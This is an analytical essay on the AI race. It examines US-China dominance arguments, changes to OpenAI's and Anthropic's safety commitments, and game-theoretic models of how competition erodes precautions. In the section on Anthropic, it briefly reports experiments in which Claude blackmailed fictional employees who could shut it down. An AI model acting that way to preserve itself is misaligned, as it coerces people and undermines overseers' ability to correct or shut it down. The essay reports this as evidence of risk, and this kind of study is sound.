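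China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. To dominate China, the United States would have to find and disable nearly all of them at once, since a few surviving weapons could destroy several American cities. Aschenbrenner describes technologies that might do this, but nobody could rehearse such an attack on the real target, so an American president would have to trust that it would work the first time.

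The lead would then have to last. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and that monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. AI may be easier to copy, because a thief needs only the files. Aschenbrenner's warnings about espionage and Anthropic's about distillation are evidence that rivals can copy American advances. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic reply that better security would prevent this. They may be right, but until that security exists, a lead is a poor basis for permanent dominance.

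A rival would also try to stop the leader from finishing. Wang made this point weeks after his advertisement, in a paper with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They wrote that a Manhattan Project for AGI "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance", when rivals might instead launch a cyberattack (Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". A country that is behind has more reason to attack while it can if it is convinced by the claim that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule for ever.

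Anthropic now relies on a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Its 2026 paper warns that the word "race" can give the "false impression that there is a finish line", and describes a continuing contest in which a lead gives democracies more influence over rules and norms. This makes the case for export controls less one-sided, because if the contest has no end, it also matters if China's chip industry catches up in fifteen years.

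### Is it worse if China has it?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes the inference that an authoritarian government is dangerous to other countries. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should worry about whether it is aggressive. Amodei himself concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China.

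The distinction is fair but does not settle the matter. Aschenbrenner points to China's declared aim of taking Taiwan, and Anthropic says that Chinese surveillance technology already helps autocrats in other countries stifle dissent. Neither point shows that China would use superintelligence to conquer the world. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend, but he argues that nobody should have to take the risk of finding out.

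Aschenbrenner's argument about permanence also applies to the United States. Obedient robot police would protect an American president from revolt as well as they would a Chinese one, and he writes that it would be difficult for "anyone" to resist the temptation to use such power. To address part of this problem, Amodei wants new civil liberties laws in the United States, or even a constitutional amendment, because AI could make possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Democracies start with courts and elections that China lacks, which is a good reason to prefer that they lead but a weaker reason to trust them with power that could make those institutions irrelevant.

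### What the winner of an unsafe race wins

If nobody can control the system that wins the race, it makes little difference which country built it. Supporters of the race accept this. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a military article in favor of the "Free World" winning, acknowledges that existential risks "remain for any winner". So the value of coming first depends on how much control over the system a country gives up to win.

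Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between speed and safety. Suppose that at a careful pace America has a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and that whichever country gets there first has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America rushes, its chance of being first rises to 80%, but the risk of losing control rises to 30% for both countries.

| Outcome | Careful pace | Rush |
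|---|---|---|
| America first, system under control | 54% | 56% |
| China first, system under control | 36% | 14% |
| Nobody in control | 10% | 30% |

The rush barely improves America's chance of a controlled victory. It mostly replaces Chinese control with control by nobody. With these numbers, if a controlled American victory is worth 100 and a catastrophe for everyone 0, rushing makes sense only if a Chinese victory is worth less than about 9, which is nearly as bad as the catastrophe. Different numbers could favour the rush, especially if speed added little danger. Anyone who argues for speed on these grounds therefore needs to estimate how much danger it adds, as well as how bad a Chinese victory would be.

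Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would remove the trade-off between speed and safety. With a two-year lead, America could stop for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe. If the lead were only two months, he expects it would race "no holds barred", and he thinks even a narrow win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". He dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. Amodei told the CFR audience that he supported talks with China but was not especially optimistic about them, though he thought strong evidence that AI was about to act against human interests might make more cooperation possible. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the whole strategy of trying to beat China "fundamentally flawed" and against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China.

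Even a large lead makes America safer only if companies use the time to work on safety. If America were two years ahead of China, OpenAI would still have no lead over Google or Anthropic, so a company that paused for six months could lose its customers to an American competitor. Aschenbrenner's solution is for the government to take over the leading laboratories. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the essay's forecasts against events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security as AI improved, but it has made commercial deals and loosened export controls.

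## The case that careful companies should stay in front, and their record

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI could cause a catastrophe, but built it anyway for much the same reason. They reasoned that other people would develop powerful AI whatever one company did, and that how dangerous it became would depend on how its builders trained, tested and released it. In their view, only a company with the most advanced models can study the dangers properly and influence how its rivals behave, so it is better for careful people to be among the leaders than to leave the lead to people who care less.

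This argument resembles the case for beating China, with rival companies in place of a rival country. But the companies also made specific promises about how they would behave in the lead, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Altman made the argument in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, months before they founded OpenAI with several others. Musk's later lawsuit against the company made the email public. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world, and said the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

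OpenAI turned the idea into commitments in its 2018 Charter. The company wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence what AGI does to society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

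Even if OpenAI's directors had put a rival's chance at 60%, they would still have had to agree that the rival was careful enough and then negotiate terms, because the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. No outsider could make them do either. The clause was a weak constraint, but OpenAI kept citing it. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

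Altman (2026) left the promise out of *Our principles*, published that April. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, since omitting the promise doesn't show that OpenAI has withdrawn it. Altman also still expects that OpenAI may have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

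Altman's reasoning has changed more clearly than the company's obligations have. In a blog post that month, which Desmarais quotes, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. In 2015 he wanted the right people to develop AGI first. By his newer argument, who develops it first matters less than how many people can use it.

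### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction following Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, according to a 2021 Financial Times report that Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*. Musk left OpenAI's board and later started xAI. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the argument that careful companies should lead to justify starting another company, and each new company adds a competitor to the race that worried its founders.

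Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest account of why safety researchers need the most advanced models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to learn how methods and dangers change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing everyone else will probably take experiments on those models.

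Anthropic admitted that this created a "difficult trade-off". Safety research at the frontier might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. The company's one example of restraint was the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. The restraint lasted only until OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and the gap between Anthropic's model and the best public ones had narrowed. It probably hurt Anthropic commercially, since the company may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot.

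Anthropic also wrote in the document that if safety proved unattainable, its job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". The software designer Andy Matuschak objected in *Anthropic* that the company had not discussed the incentives that would push its founders, funders and staff to go faster, or explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

Amodei described the dangers more vividly in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. They might have hostile aims, or terrorists might hire them, or a dictator might own them. Even if they were peaceful, they could put most people out of work, and the speed of change could cause harm that nobody foresaw. As evidence that companies cannot yet control AI reliably,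 he cites experiments in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. He thinks such problems are solvable and rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable. He also lists AI companies among those who might abuse the technology, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

Amodei considers it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. He writes that the recipe is simple and that if "one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." By September, though, he was calling on the industry to slow down together.

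This case depends heavily on the claim that AI would advance "nearly as fast" without Anthropic. If that is true, Anthropic does little harm by joining the race. But Anthropic also claims to have a large effect on how its rivals behave. Both claims can be true if rivals copy its safety practices much more readily than they respond to its products. The world would be better off if Anthropic brought dangerous systems forward by three months and persuaded every company to test them properly, but less safe if it brought them forward by two years and rivals copied only the paperwork.

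### How a race to the top would work

Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. Amodei (2026) explained the mechanism in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people who want to work for a responsible company choose Anthropic over its rivals. Amodei asks recruits to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety research that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

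He adds that the aim is to set an example, not to rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes that the two are hard to separate. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record still supports the strategy.

Amodei's account of recruits is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can choose among employers who badly want them. But it is his own recollection, and a rival can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Pressure from recruits should work best for practices that they can see and companies can afford. It should work worst for slowing down, because a rival loses money by copying a delay and may gain customers by ignoring it. Recruits who want to work on the best models may not reward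 a delay either.

Amodei partly accepts this. In January he described a "prisoner's dilemma" over classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that removes them saves money but increases the danger for everyone.

### The practices that spread

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which companies state what dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards each ability requires. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed, and trace parts of California's, New York's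 and the European Union's AI laws to these frameworks.

Anthropic deserves credit for going first, but it developed the policy with advice from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. By October 2023, the British government was also urging companies to adopt such policies, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledged at the time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Some of them might have done so without Anthropic's example, and the timing alone doesn't show how much recruits influenced them.

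So far, classifiers have spread less widely than the document that many companies copied. This is unsurprising given the companies' incentives, because classifiers add to the cost of every answer. Anthropic introduced them in 2025, and Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Some competitors now use them, but not all.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy also committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay new ones, whenever its ability to make them more capable outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. This promise would have been much more expensive to copy. In a footnote about avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose the same risk.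 A month later it told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, and called the pledge to pause perhaps its most notable feature.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differs from the original as follows.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic will hold back | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | When it has a "significant lead", or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
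| If competitors are careless | Their risks do not excuse Anthropic's own, outside an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may continue, and publishes its assessment of the risk |
| Strongest safeguards for future models | Anthropic must have them in place first | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone |

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the reason in an interview that Futurism quotes: "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

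The change was less sudden than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund found that the second version of the policy, from 2024, already had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025 the company also narrowed its protections against model theft to cover fewer kinds of insiders. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and few readers would have guessed from this how much the footnote allowed.

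Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". His explanation of the change differs from Kaplan's. He had pushed for it for about a year, mainly because he thought the old design was flawed. Anthropic would have had to protect the most dangerous models from government spies, which he thought it could not do in time without stopping development, potentially for years. The company therefore had a reason to avoid concluding that a model had reached the threshold for that protection. A policy that discourages honest testing can make a company less safe, which is a better argument for the revision than the one about competitors.

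Karnofsky also argues that a unilateral pause would probably not have led governments to act. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its models were safe from misuse by people trying to make biological weapons, so it introduced stronger safeguards. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still could not show that the models were dangerous. He expects a long period in which companies can prove neither safety nor danger, and thinks that pausing during it would look like a false alarm.

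Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it was unlikely to honour, and they value the company's new duty to publish a risk report every three to six months. But they also point out that something is lost, because an actual pause would have been a credible sign that a leading developer considered the danger serious, and a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release would not get the same reaction.

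Tegmark was harsher, saying in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the labs give in to the incentives and that Anthropic is the most striking case because it "always talk[ed] such a big game about safety".

Anthropic had warned about competitive races in March 2023, six months before it made a pledge that was supposed to hold in spite of them. Yet the revision follows from the company's underlying argument. If careful people do good only by staying near the front, they cannot credibly promise to fall behind. The new condition has the same problem, because delaying a model uses up a company's lead, and the obligation to delay ends when the lead does. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July 2026.

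The old pledge did achieve something before the February change. Karnofsky doubts that, without something very much like it, Anthropic would have made its models so resistant to misuse by people trying to make chemical and biological weapons, because the work required the cooperation of many busy teams with other priorities. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The change weakened the company's promises about how it would handle more dangerous future models.

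### What OpenAI said and what it asked for

OpenAI called for regulation in 2023, but it had also lobbied for lighter rules in Europe. On 16 May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models, set safety standards for them and require independent audits. In June, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials over the AI Act in 2022. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as inherently "high-risk", a category that brings strict legal duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify these systems as inherently high-risk. In late May, Altman had also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the remark within days.

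These positions do not flatly contradict each other. The lobbying came before the testimony, and a person can consistently think that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that much stronger models would need a licence. But the European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while the licence it asked for would mostly have affected systems that did not exist yet and so would have done little to restrict its business at the time.

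A smaller change, to OpenAI's mission statement, has drawn more attention. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the revisions eventually removed the word "safely". Willison (2026) compared the versions year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that in 2024 the company cut several sentences down to one, which promised to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

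The edit looks worse than it is, because the 2018 Charter also states the mission without "safely", in almost the same words, and mentions safe AGI in the next sentence. The missing promise to assist a safer project is better evidence that OpenAI has changed, because that promise would have required the company to act.

A study of OpenAI's vocabulary shows that word counts can reveal little about safety. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 454 documents that the company wrote or co-wrote between December 2015 and July 2025: 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that mention ethics. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counted each concept by year, used software to sort phrases into themes, and read the passages about ethics.

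Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the peak year, these words appeared seven times on the website, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new compliance officer and used the word only in his previous job title at Uber. Research publications mentioned ethics more often, in 31 of 180, and two of the three that mentioned it most had outside co-authors.

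Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, which pushes questions of justice to the margins, and that this amounts to "ethics washing", the use of ethical language for reputation. The counts support the first conclusion, at least for the website, but do not establish the second. The charge of ethics washing fits poorly with how rarely OpenAI uses the word "ethics", and proving it would require comparing what the company wrote with what it did, which the researchers leave to future work. They also report yearly totals without adjusting for how much OpenAI published, so some of the rise in "safety" may come from an increase in the amount of text on the website.

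By their count, OpenAI used the word "safety" more in 2024 than in any other year they studied, even though it dropped "safely" from its mission that year. A critic could cite the change to the mission and a defender the frequency of the word on the website, but neither shows how OpenAI tests its models.

### What caution has cost

A company's financial sacrifices are harder to fake than its language. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points to follow its mission, but he gave no total. The examples with some detail are classifiers, which add 5% to the cost of some models, and the delayed release of Claude in 2022. Neither kept the company from growing. Amodei notes that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in a year when it publicly disagreed with the government about AI policy.

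In a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The government cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its contract gave the military a lot of discretion.

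Both sides of the argument can cite this case. Customers rewarded Anthropic's refusal, as the race to the top predicts. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. But the military had another supplier of capable models the same day, which fits the argument that somebody else will build it.

Amodei supports legislation in addition to relying on example and reputation. He wrote in January that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", the risks of AI acting against human wishes, and that he saw legislation as the only solution. Anthropic supported the transparency laws that California and New York passed. Williams and Freund argued in March that the company still seemed to be doing less than its own logic required, since a company that cannot reasonably slow down alone should be pressing hard for rules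 that slow everyone. Tegmark told Axios that the laboratories might have prevented the race from escalating if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. In November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief executive was asking for legal speed limits on the whole industry.

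## The case that racing itself creates the danger

A chief executive who asks for speed limits on his own industry accepts part of an argument that critics of the AI race had been making for years. They say that competition can make AI dangerous even if every competitor would prefer to be careful, so how competitors try to win matters more than which one succeeds.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, soon after the first "arms race" headlines. They separate the risks of talking about a race, of having one, and of somebody winning it. Talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict between states more likely. Winning is also dangerous, and people who want America to beat China tend to overlook the dangers of an American victory.

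The least obvious of these claims is that talk of a race can itself create danger. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh to argue that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely because people start to treat ethical considerations as impediments. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the arms race narrative is a mistaken view of AI's risks and adds new ones. Both works describe effects that such talk could have, but neither measures whether it has had them.

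The best-known complaint about an actual race is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 and signed by more than 30,000 people. It described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. The letter called for every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly.

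The letter did not ask any company to stop alone. Elon Musk signed it and founded xAI in the same year. This fits the letter's account of the problem, even though it looks hypocritical, because a person can want everyone to stop and still compete if others carry on.

### How careful teams end up taking risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a simple model of how this happens. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

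A team scores 1 if it builds AI safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The model then has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. With n teams, each one sets

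s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. To derive this, assume that every team sets s = kc for some constant k, and consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. The cut costs the team something if it would have won anyway. It would have won if all its rivals were less capable, which has probability (c/μ)^(n−1). In those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so its expected loss is ε(c/μ)^(n−1).
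2. The cut also lets the team overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. Scores equal (1 − k)c, so an extra ε of score beats rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher. The chance that this changes the winner is (n − 1)c^(n−2)/μ^(n−1) × ε/(1 − k).
3. Each extra win is worth kce, because the team replaces a rival's win, worth kc(1 − e), with its own, worth kc.
4. In equilibrium, the gain equals the loss. Most terms cancel, leaving ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(e(n − 1) + 1).

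Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula without assuming in advance that safety is proportional to capability.

For example, two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and maximum enmity choose safety levels of 0.4 and 0.3, which gives them scores of 0.4 and 0.3. The more capable team wins and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If both had taken full precautions, the same team would have won with no risk. The most capable team always wins in this version of the model, so reducing precautions adds danger without changing the winner.

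The average risk depends on the winner's average capability. The best of n teams has an expected capability of nμ/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two teams with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1. In that case the winner sets its safety at half its capability, or 1/3 on average, which leaves a disaster risk of 2/3. With five teams, the risk rises to 5/6. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, it falls to 5/9.

The risk falls much further when skill matters more than recklessness. At μ = 4, with two teams and e = 1, any team with a capability above 2 takes full precautions. The winner's capability is below 2 only if both teams' capabilities are, which happens a quarter of the time. The average risk in those cases is 1/3, so the overall risk is 1/12.

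These figures assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody knows the real value of μ, so they are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer. Lower enmity always helps. Having fewer teams usually helps too, which counts against the idea that another careful company makes the industry safer merely by joining it. One exception is at μ = 4 and e = 0.5, where five teams are slightly safer than two because five are less likely to all be weak.

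### Why knowing your rivals can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s. Winning this way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it is tempted to cut safety whenever se is greater than Δ. To remove the temptation, the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e.

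Two strong teams can be very dangerous when each knows the other's capability. For example, with capabilities of 3.5 and 3.4, μ = 4 and e = 1, both teams take full precautions if neither knows the other's capability. If both know, the leader sets its safety at 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

The table gives the average risk of disaster from the paper's formulas, including a case in which teams do not even know their own capability.

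| | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team has less reason to gamble when it does not know that it is weak or that a rival is close. In the third row, though, learning about rivals reduces the risk, because some leading teams discover that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

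In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that this reassuring effect is usually the stronger one. In their model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. The model by Armstrong and colleagues describes an unusually decisive race, because even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

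Secrecy also does harm that a model of a single race does not capture, because companies cannot keep an agreement to slow down if they can't tell whether others are cheating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar problem, in which rivals see what a company has built internally only after a delay. So companies may need information about close rivals to end an unregulated race, even though that information can also make the race more dangerous.

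### What talk can change

The model's results depend partly on enmity between teams and on beliefs about how close a rival is. Speeches and essays can change both, though they do not change how capable a team is.

The claim that the loser will live under a permanent dictatorship pushes enmity (e) towards 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 42% to 67% for two teams that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1. The model leaves out values of e above 1, which would describe people who say they would rather be dead than live under the enemy.

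The model doesn't include mistaken beliefs either, but its logic extends to them. If a leader is 0.8 ahead and e = 1, it can set its safety at 0.8 and accept a 20% risk. If somebody convinces that leader that the gap is only 0.2, it will accept an 80% risk to defend a lead that was never in danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise warn that overestimating a rival can lead a country to invest too much in capability. Altman's story in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" could have had this effect if the officials who heard it had believed it.

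By the same reasoning, telling officials that America has a comfortable lead should make a race safer, but companies seeking government money or faster permits have little reason to tell them so.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points out that the United States developed the first atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, and that it went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945 despite concerns about a catastrophe. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, but by then the programme that this fear had helped create had its own momentum.

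Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but also built up risk for the player who made them. The experiment found that falling behind drove players to take risks. This supports the idea that people's beliefs about their position affect how cautious they are, but the players really were behind, and the experiment did not test whether a speech could make them feel that way. Company directors also answer to lawyers and customers, which the players did not.

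Talk of a race could also create the competitor it describes. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a Cambridge University essay collection whose contributors worry less about whether the arms race framing is accurate than that it could become self-fulfilling.

### What the simple model leaves out

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not generally abandon safety testing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why AI should be different. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive in established industries. The model by Armstrong and colleagues includes none of these, so its teams can win with an unsafe product and face no penalty unless the disaster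 happens.

In AI these protections exist but are weaker. Customers cannot easily judge whether a complex AI system is safe, and many of the people it harms will not be customers. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would cause more damage than it could pay for. If AI advances in sudden leaps, one company could gain a huge advantage before the market or the courts respond. Liability and customer pressure should therefore work reasonably well against a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but poorly against the catastrophe that the race model describes.

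Armstrong and colleagues model a race that happens once, but real companies release one system after another. A company that cuts corners on one system can expect its rivals to do the same on the next, which gives it a reason to keep to a shared standard. Askell and colleagues say that one-off models are therefore more likely to make people too pessimistic than too optimistic. But companies lose this reason to cooperate if they believe the next system will settle the race for good, because nobody could retaliate afterwards. The claim that whoever reaches superintelligence first will rule for ever therefore makes cooperation harder, even if it doesn't make companies distrust each other more.

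Askell and colleagues treat the race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Companies cooperate by keeping their investment in safety at an acceptable level, and they can still compete on everything else. A company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, gains more when everyone is careful, and suffers more when nobody is. It also has more reason if it would lose little by being the only careful company and gain little by being the only careless one.

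Given these conditions, correcting false beliefs about rivals can build trust, and fines reduce the gain from cutting corners. Askell and colleagues also cite OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project, which would have reduced the danger of a close finish.

The model also assumes that the race ends when someone builds the first powerful AI. Askell and colleagues think the race may instead be perpetual, with companies always trying to stay ahead. Even then, they expect the pressure on safety to persist as long as being early brings a moderate advantage. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing but a low risk sustains it. So companies that think each step is fairly safe may keep racing even as the small risks add up.

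### When a catastrophe is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues score a disaster at 0, so a team with maximum enmity considers it no worse than a rival's safe success. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let a catastrophe be far worse than any defeat. Two states each choose either to race or to pause and make their systems safe. A state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all contest, a rival's safe win is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be as large as a state thinks it should be.

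For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas in the paper give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits of a safe win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Even selfish states will therefore not necessarily race, and the belief that the winner takes everything makes a race more likely. When one state is well ahead, the leader may instead pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

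The model favours pausing by assuming that a state that pauses can still win and that its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. This assumption is important because, in reality, a pause might last years without anyone learning how to control such a system. Two of the seven researchers behind the model also work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. The argument still works if states care only about themselves, as long as they believe that losing control would be considerably worse for them than coming second.

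### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. Those assumptions, which they accept for the sake of argument, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage and that states understand this.

In this argument, the first danger is war, since a rival has reason to attack before the leader finishes. America could avoid war if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. America could also try to keep the project secret, but data centres that large are hard to hide. China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Stopping Chinese spies from stealing the technology would protect America's lead, but it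 would also give China more reason to use force.

The next danger is loss of control. A lead can become decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and that speed also leaves the least time to learn how to control each new system. The last danger is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could use it to end democracy at home.

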